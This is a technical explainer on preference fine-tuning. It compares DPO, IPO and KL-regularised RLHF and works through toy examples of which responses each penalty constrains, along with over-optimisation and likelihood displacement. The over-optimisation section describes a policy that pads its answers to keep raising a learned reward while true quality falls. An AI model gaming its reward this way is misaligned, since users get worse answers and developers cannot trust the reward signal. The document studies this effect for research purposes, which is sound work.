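# Regularising preference fine-tuning over a model's whole output distribution

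## Preference fine-tuning and the penalty for departing from the starting model

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. People, or another model in their place, read two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. This stage usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

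Most preference fine-tuning methods penalise the model for moving too far from the starting model. Developers have good reason to stay near the starting model because it already writes fluent text, and the comparisons are a limited and noisy guide to what people want. The methods differ in how much the penalty covers. Some penalise departure across all the responses the model could give to a prompt. Others constrain only the responses in the dataset. The best known of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Some later researchers argue that the narrower constraint lets the model drift towards responses nobody has compared, and that a wider penalty would prevent this.

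### Policies, prompts and pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

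The model can be treated as a probability distribution over complete responses to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The set of possible responses is finite but combinatorially large, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) put it in *The Importance of Online Data*. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ responses of exactly twenty tokens, so any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

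The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, normally begins as an identical copy, and training then adjusts its weights $\theta$.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). In the standard recipe, the reference model generates both responses and human labellers choose between them, but this recipe is not always followed. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection of 170,000 dialogues, contains responses from a model whose identity they did not know. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the preferred responses came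 from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the dispreferred ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Such pairs may include few responses that the policy being trained would produce.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the two scores like this:

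$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95% chance. Because only the difference in reward matters, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, a property DPO depends on.

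The model simplifies by assuming one scale of quality behind all the judgements, which makes preferences transitive on the whole. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of preference-learning methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that different annotators want different things.

In the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers next train a separate reward model. They take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$ for a prompt and response, and adjust its weights $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means minimising

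$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)]$$

where $\Delta_\phi$ is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the dispreferred one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The finished reward model will give a number for any response whatever. For responses unlike those in the pairs, though, that number is an extrapolation, and nothing in the training loss has checked it.

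### The objective with its penalty

The policy should now earn high reward while staying close to the reference model. The standard objective puts the two aims in one expression:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ controls how heavily the objective penalises departure from the starting model. Developers have typically maximised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates responses from the current policy, scores them and shifts probability towards those that scored well.

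Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the output. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), the best policy puts all its probability on the one response with the highest score, however improbable that response was under the reference model.

Written out, the divergence for one prompt is

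$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the sum runs over every possible token sequence. This is the sense in which the penalty covers the whole distribution. No computer can add up $10^{94}$ terms, so developers estimate the sum, usually by sampling. They draw responses from the policy, compute the log probability of each under both models, subtract, and average the differences. A single sample can give a negative value, although the true divergence is never below zero, and the estimate is only as good as the number of samples allows. The policy changes with each update, so the samples have to be fresh. Responses that the policy generates as it stands during training are called on-policy samples, and producing them one token at a time is a large part of what makes RLHF expensive.

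The penalty covers every response, but it weights each term by $\pi(y\mid x)$, so a response that the policy almost never gives contributes almost nothing. If the policy later starts to give that response more often, both its weight and the penalty grow.

The divergence above is the reverse KL, which averages over responses drawn from the policy. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL:

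$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This version averages over responses drawn from the reference model. Song and colleagues stress that this matters in practice because the reference model is frozen, so a developer can generate its responses once before training and reuse them throughout.

The two directions also penalise different changes. In a toy example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001.

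| Change in the policy | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves probability to C, which was very unlikely | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Abandons B, which was common | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 2.08 |

Reverse KL heavily penalises a model for putting new probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model, while forward KL heavily penalises it for dropping responses that the reference model often gives. Reverse KL is therefore the natural penalty for preventing drift towards strange outputs. Lambert reports that it remains the usual penalty in RLHF as of 2026.

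### The best policy in closed form

The objective has an exact solution, and its derivation takes only a few lines. Fix one prompt. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ lets the three terms merge into one logarithm:

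$$\min_\pi \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominator, taken over all responses, does not add up to one. Call its total

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

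and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The choice of policy has no effect on $Z(x)$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

The best policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases from its reference value by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

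The formula also assigns a probability to every response, including those no labeller saw. A response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$, a threshold that depends on the prompt. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability.

### How DPO follows

The closed form is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is another sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. They took the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved for the reward. The answer is shortest in terms of the log ratio between a policy and the reference model, $h_\pi(x,y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive for responses that the policy has made more likely:

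$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big]$$

Put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, insert this difference into the loss for a reward model, and the outcome is the DPO loss:

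$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio, acts as the reward and is usually called the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss gives each response in a pair a 50% probability of being preferred. Each update then raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to that of the dispreferred one. Updates are larger for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly.

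Training this way is considerably more convenient because it needs no reward model and generates no text. For each pair, it needs only four numbers, the log probabilities of the two responses under the two models. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related loss, uses the same four numbers but sets a fixed target for the difference between the two log ratios and penalises the squared distance from it. Losses of this family are called direct preference losses.

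However, cancelling $Z(x)$ removes from the loss the only term that depended on the other responses to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF, but Raheja and Pochhi note that it enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and does not actively constrain the policy during training.

### Over-optimisation

A learned reward only approximates what people want, so optimising it hard eventually makes answers worse. Suppose labellers tend to prefer fuller answers, and the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. At first the policy stops giving curt replies, which helps users. Later it pads every answer, and the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. This later phase is called over-optimisation.

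Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised model does improve on its measure, but the measure no longer tracks the goal. The distinction is less clear for DPO than for RLHF, because in DPO one network serves as both the policy and the learned reward.

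Observing the effect requires some measure of true quality, and asking people at every step is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold scores rose and then fell.

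Later work still plots quality against KL divergence from the reference model, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) treats this divergence as a budget that optimisation uses up. DPO has no separate proxy to plot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures true quality by GPT-4's judgements of the policy's responses, and reports over-optimisation with DPO too. Rafailov and colleagues had already wondered whether a slight late decline in one of their experiments was an instance of over-optimisation.

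### Unseen responses and unfamiliar prompts

Claims that one method "generalises better" than another can mean two things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Even on a familiar prompt, a policy may give a response that is absent from the preference data. A small experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) isolates this case, using eight prompts, eight possible responses and small neural networks in place of language models. After DPO training, some responses outside the preference data were more probable than under the reference model; the probability of one rose from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's separately trained reward model also overrated some responses missing from the data, but the explicit KL penalty limited the effect on the policy. The experiment shows that this drift can happen, but it is too simple to indicate much about the size of the drift in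 real language models.

The penalty in the KL-regularised objective is an average over training prompts, and it covers all possible responses to those prompts only. When the model receives an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the penalty can therefore restrain it only indirectly, through the network's shared weights.

Rafailov and colleagues ran an early test of how DPO and PPO policies perform on a new kind of prompt. They trained the policies to summarise Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, with GPT-4 comparing each summary with a human-written one. At the lowest sampling temperature, which makes the model pick its most probable token each time, DPO won 36% of the comparisons and PPO 26%. On Reddit posts the figures had been about 61% and 57%. PPO did worse on the news articles even though its objective includes the full-distribution penalty and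 it trained on extra unlabelled prompts. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence, and it comes from a single comparison with a single base model, but it is some evidence against the assumption that a wider penalty automatically helps on new kinds of prompt.

### The argument in six steps

The case for penalising departure over the whole distribution runs as follows.

1. The KL-regularised objective penalises departure on every response the policy might give, in proportion to how often the policy would give it.
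2. DPO and similar losses constrain only the responses in the preference pairs. The rest are free, apart from the requirement that all probabilities add up to one.
3. During training, probability drifts to those unseen responses.
4. Learned preferences are least reliable on unseen responses, because no comparison has checked them there. The drift therefore leads to over-optimisation.
5. A penalty over the full distribution stops the drift, and so reduces over-optimisation.
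6. As a result, the policy behaves better on unfamiliar inputs, both unseen responses and new kinds of prompt.

The claims about what the two losses cover are mathematical and can be checked against the formulas, but the drift also depends on the network. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so training on a pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside it, and the loss alone does not determine how. Song and colleagues argue that when the network extrapolates well, DPO can shift probability from two mediocre responses in the data to a better one that is not in the data. Without such extrapolation, they add, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a bad response.

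Published accounts also disagree about whether a higher KL penalty helps. Lambert writes that it reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance from the reference model, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain of that kind in their experiments, though they cautioned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Even if the penalty does stop the drift on training prompts, separate evidence is needed to show that it improves behaviour on new prompts.

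## Which responses a direct preference loss constrains

For a single preference pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy through one number, the gap between the two log ratios:

$$\rho_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_\theta)$, so any two policies with the same gap $\rho_\theta$ have the same loss, whatever probabilities they assign to other responses. The probabilities of the two compared responses can also differ between these policies, since multiplying both by the same factor leaves the gap unchanged. DPO therefore constrains the ratio of the two probabilities, but their combined probability can rise or fall.

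Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, describe this as a problem with two unknowns and one equation. Suppose training brings the model's predicted chance of preferring $y_w$ to $1-\varepsilon$. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and any two probabilities in that ratio will do, including two that are both close to zero. More comparisons on the same prompt help only in part. If they link $n$ responses together, they fix $n-1$ ratios and still leave the total probability of the group open.

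### Two policies with the same loss

In this example, a prompt has four possible responses. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B, and $\beta = 1$. The in-sample penalty in the last column is the reverse KL sum restricted to A and B.

| | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | Full reverse KL | In-sample penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
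| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.288 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Policy 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.288 | 4.18 | −0.115 |

Policy 1 moves probability from B to A and leaves the other responses unchanged, as a developer would hope. Policy 2 almost always gives D, a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time and that was not included in any comparison. Both policies make A three times as likely as B, so the gap is $\log 3$ and the DPO loss is the same for both.

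The full reverse KL is about forty times larger for policy 2 than for policy 1, and nearly all of it comes from D. The in-sample penalty has no term for D. Policy 2 makes both A and B less likely than the reference model does, so both log ratios are negative, and so is the penalty. A developer who relied on that penalty would rate policy 2 as closer to the reference model than policy 1, and even closer than the reference model itself.

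This happens because a single term of the sum, $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, reaches its minimum at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}/e$, about 37% of the reference probability, rather than at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a true KL divergence, probability taken from one response has to go to another, and the resulting positive terms always at least make up for the negative ones. The restricted sum leaves those positive terms out.

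### The narrower objective behind the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the KL-regularised objective. Asadi and colleagues show that the same loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the set $S_x$ of responses to prompt $x$ that appear in the dataset:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

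The argument is easiest to follow by asking what a little extra probability on one response is worth. For a response in the dataset, the objective changes at the rate

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,h_\pi(x,y) - \beta$$

where $h_\pi$ is again the log ratio between the policy and the reference model. For an unseen response the rate is simply $r(x,y)$, because no penalty applies. At the optimum these rates must be equal for all responses that have any probability, since otherwise moving some probability from a lower rate to a higher one would improve the objective. Setting the rates equal for two responses in the dataset gives

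$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO follows from this identity. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model produces the standard loss, unchanged. This is Lemma 3.1 of the paper.

Although the loss is the same, the best policy under the narrower objective is very different. Let $\hat r$ be the highest reward of any unseen response. If that response has some probability at the optimum, setting its rate equal to that of a response in the dataset gives

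$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta\,-\,1}$$

When some unseen response has a reward at least as high as $r(x,y)$, the exponent is −1 or lower. The optimum then cuts the probability of $y$ by at least a factor of $e$, even if labellers preferred $y$ (Lemma 3.2). The extra −1 comes from the last $-\beta$ in the rate for dataset responses, a constant that applies only to those responses. Under the full KL penalty, the same constant applies to every response, so it cancels.

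A preferred response can gain probability only if its reward exceeds that of the best unseen response by more than $\beta$. Asadi and colleagues think some unseen response probably scores at least as well as those in the dataset, because a dataset may contain only two of the possible responses to a prompt.

The four-response example shows how far apart the two optima can be. Suppose A and D each have a reward of $\log 3$ (about 1.10), and B and C each have a reward of zero.

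| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, full-distribution penalty | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Best policy, in-sample penalty | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 |

A is three times as likely as B under both optima, as the DPO loss requires. With the full penalty, D's probability roughly doubles from its low base. With the in-sample penalty, D gets all the probability not assigned to A or B, and C gets none because its reward is lower than D's. If the unseen responses, C and D, both had rewards below about −0.53, the in-sample optimum would give them no probability.

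Policy 2 is not always the better choice under the narrower objective, because the reward counts as well as the penalty. If A's reward is $\log 3$ and B's and C's are zero, policy 2 scores higher than policy 1 under this objective only when D's reward exceeds about 0.43. Under the full penalty, the threshold is 5.0. In both cases the choice depends on D's reward, though no labeller has judged D.

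Lemma 3.1 shows that the DPO loss is compatible with both objectives, so it cannot enforce the difference between them. This does not mean that DPO optimises the narrower objective. Lemma 3.2 describes the optimum of that objective, and this optimum depends on rewards for unseen responses, which do not appear in the DPO loss. Asadi and colleagues say only that the lemma hints at why the probabilities of both compared responses often fall in practice. Their algorithm, C2-DPO, adds a penalty meant to stop both probabilities from falling together.

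### How much regularisation remains

The DPO loss still contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$, so it does regularise in some way. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, work out how. They write DPO, IPO and several related losses in one form, $\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}[f(\beta\rho_\theta)]$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses come from and $f$ is a convex function. For DPO, $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$. Training begins at the reference model, where every gap is zero, so they expand the loss around that point:

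$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\rho_\theta] + \frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\rho_\theta^2\big]$$

For DPO this becomes

$$0.693 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\rho_\theta] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\rho_\theta^2\big]$$

The middle term rewards the policy for widening the gap in favour of the preferred response. The last term, the regulariser, penalises large gaps in either direction. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of $\log 3$, the approximation gives 0.295 and the true loss is 0.288, so the approximation is still accurate at the distance of the two policies above.

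The regulariser is a squared difference between log ratios, averaged over the responses in the data. Unlike a KL divergence, it gives no weight to responses outside the data and measures only differences within a pair. A policy that made A and B each a hundred times less likely would have a gap of zero and incur no penalty.

There is one case in which the regulariser does the same work as the reverse KL penalty, and that is when both responses are fresh, independent samples from the current policy. Writing $h$ for a response's log ratio, the gradient of the reverse KL is

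$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[h(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

A second term drops out because probabilities always add up to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero. Now draw two responses from the policy and differentiate half the squared gap, treating the samples as fixed:

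$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(h(y_1)-h(y_2))\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2))\big]$$

The cross terms average to zero for the same reason, leaving twice the KL gradient. Both penalties then push the weights in the same direction, and changing $\beta$ can compensate for the factor of two. DPO uses stored responses instead, so the match weakens as the policy moves away from the distribution that produced them.

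Tang and colleagues give a toy case in which reducing the squared penalty need not reduce the KL divergence. The reference and data distributions each have three humps, but in different places. The policy is a copy of the reference that can only slide left or right. Both penalties are zero when it has not moved, but the squared penalty has other low points some distance away, and the policy may descend towards one of those instead.

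Tang and colleagues also tracked the squared penalty and the KL divergence while training 700-million-parameter models to summarise text. With a large $\beta$, the squared penalty stayed small and the two rose and fell together. With a small $\beta$, the squared penalty grew quickly and their relationship became hard to see. Even where the two moved together, the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32. Tang and colleagues take this as a warning that small changes in the penalty can bring much bigger changes in KL. This is true in absolute terms, though both quantities grew by the same proportion, about a hundredfold.

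### What IPO repairs and what it leaves

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to address a weakness in DPO's regularisation. If every judge always prefers A to B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens and never reaches a minimum. In the limit, the optimal policy gives B zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. People may rarely agree so completely, but a dataset with one label per pair contains no evidence of disagreement.

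IPO replaces the logistic function with a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(\rho_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The loss now has a minimum at a finite gap of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, which means raising the probability ratio between the two responses by a factor of about 148. Beyond the target, the gradient reverses and reduces the gap.

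Tang and colleagues reran an example from Azar and colleagues that shows the effect. The reference model gives each of three responses a third of the time, and the dataset always ranks the first above the second and the second above the third. DPO converges on giving the first response every time, even with $\beta = 1$. In the version of IPO that Tang and colleagues use, where the target is $1/\beta$, the optimum instead gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

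In their summarisation experiments, IPO policies had a lower median KL divergence than DPO policies with the same $\beta$ only when regularisation was strong (large $\beta$). At small values, the two differed little. They add that DPO is also reasonably well behaved in practice, where preferences are almost never fully consistent.

Every response in that example appears in the data, but IPO does not constrain responses that are absent from it. Its loss depends on the same gap as DPO's, so policies 1 and 2 have the same IPO loss, 0.358 with $\beta = 1$. More generally, Song and colleagues prove that even a policy with the lowest possible IPO loss can have an infinite reverse KL if the reference model gives some response a probability of zero. Real language models give nearly every response at least a tiny probability, so the divergence would be very large rather than infinite.

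### When DPO and the KL-regularised objective agree

All of this is consistent with the mathematics behind the claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the policy that minimises a direct preference loss is also the best KL-regularised policy for some reward function, and that this reward function minimises the corresponding loss for reward models. The proof uses only the closed form of the best KL-regularised policy, since any policy is the optimum for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

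The difficulty is that "some reward function" can be one the data doesn't support. Policy 2 is also the best KL-regularised policy for a reward function that rates A at −2.59, B at −3.69, C at −2.94 and D at 4.55. These rewards fit the comparison between A and B exactly as well as policy 1's do, but they place D more than 7 units above A, which nothing in the data supports.

The equivalence is useful only if the implicit reward is the one people actually hold. Song and colleagues point out that this requires the two rewards to match for every prompt and response, apart from a constant for each prompt, and they call such accuracy unrealistic. Supervised learning can at best make the error small on average over responses like those in the training data, so the error on rare responses can still be very large.

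Suppose, for instance, that all responses to a prompt are equally good, so the reference model is already the best policy. Training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one half and scales all the others down equally. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's implicit reward overrates that response by 13.8 units relative to the others. The squared error is 191, but the reference model almost never gives the response, so the average squared error over the reference model's outputs is only about 0.0002, and the implicit reward is nearly perfect by that measure. The reverse KL, however, is 6.2, because the trained policy gives users that response half the time.

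In RLHF, the explicit KL penalty would limit the damage from such an error, as it did for PPO in the small eight-response experiment, but DPO has no equivalent penalty.

### Evidence that beta restrains unseen responses anyway

Asadi and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence that leaving responses outside the preference pairs unconstrained may matter less than it seems. They ran DPO with several values of $\beta$ on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. They started from the supervised checkpoint of Zephyr-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model. After training, they estimated the full reverse KL from 32 responses per test prompt, drawn from each policy. Larger values of $\beta$ gave smaller divergences, even though the loss had no term for responses outside the pairs.

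Their explanation is that DPO gives a model little incentive to move probability towards responses quite different from those in the dataset. An explicit penalty on unseen responses may therefore be unnecessary. The summarisation experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest the same, since a larger $\beta$ also kept their policies closer to the starting model.

The measurement is sensible because its samples come from the trained policy, so a response like D in policy 2 would show up immediately. Rare departures are harder to catch. A response that the policy gives 1% of the time has only about a 28% chance of appearing among 32 samples, though averaging over many prompts partly makes up for this.

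The experiment does not fully support the conclusion. It shows that $\beta$ affects the divergence, but it does not include a run with an explicit penalty on unseen responses, so it cannot show that such a penalty would add nothing. The divergence may also be smaller at one setting than at another without being small enough at either. The paper acknowledges at the end that DPO does move probability to unseen responses, and that researchers do not clearly understand which kinds of response gain probability.

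### What shared weights contribute

If the loss does not constrain unseen responses, any effect $\beta$ has on them must come from the network and the way it learns.

A model that shares no parameters between responses stores a separate score for each one. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. A DPO update on A and B raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves the scores of C and D unchanged. In the four-response example, training from the reference model until the gap widens to $\log 3$ gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.01, which are very close to policy 1. Policy 2 has the same loss, but gradient descent would never reach it from this starting point. So the freedom the loss leaves is not enough on its own to cause a large drift.

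A language model computes the scores of all its responses from shared parameters. Song and colleagues give about the simplest example of this, with three responses described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The model has one weight for each of the two features, and a response's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Both weights start at 1, so each response starts with a probability of one third.

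Now suppose the dataset contains only one comparison, in which the second response is preferred to the third. To widen the gap between their scores, training has to raise the first weight and lower the second. The second response has equal amounts of both features, so its score does not change, while the third response's score falls. The first response, which is not in the data, has only the feature whose weight went up, so its score rises. When the gap reaches $\log 3$, the three responses have probabilities 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. The preferred response has become less likely, and the probability of the unseen response has more than doubled. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the features correspond to quality.

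The same example suggests why Asadi and colleagues found that $\beta$ works. For the model to predict the recorded preference with 75% confidence, the gap has to reach $\log 3/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the unseen response then has a probability of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap has to be ten times as large, and the unseen response gets more than 99.99% of the probability. A larger $\beta$ lets training settle after a smaller change in the weights, so the probabilities of unseen responses, which depend on the same weights, also change less.

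That restraint is indirect. How far an unseen response moves for a given change in the gap depends on what it shares with the compared responses, and a developer cannot determine this from the loss. Because $\beta$ governs the compared and the unseen responses together, raising it to hold back the first response in this example also leaves a smaller difference between the second and the third, which is the only difference the labellers asked for.

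## Where probability goes when unseen responses are left free

DPO training often makes preferred responses less likely than they were under the reference model, even as it widens the gap between them and the dispreferred ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Asadi and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers that report it, and in their own experiments the sum of the two log ratios fell steeply during training. Since probabilities add up to one, any probability the compared responses lose goes to other responses.

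Some researchers look for the cause in the policies that minimise the loss, others look in the steps that training takes, and others point to pairs whose two responses are very similar.

### Optima that almost never give a preferred response

The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so the policies with the lowest losses have enormous gaps. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) describe these policies in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming a finite dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and a model with a separate parameter for every response. Under these assumptions, a policy minimises the loss exactly when the total probability of the dispreferred responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability above zero, however small.

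In the earlier four-response example, where labellers preferred A to B, suppose a policy gives A one time in a million, B with probability $10^{-30}$, and D the rest of the time. With $\beta = 1$, its DPO loss is about $10^{-24}$. A policy that gives A 99.9% of the time and B 0.1% has a much higher loss, 0.001. Fisch and colleagues say that a larger $\beta$ can only slow the optimiser's approach to a degenerate policy. They also argue that the assumptions are more realistic than they look, since most datasets have one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

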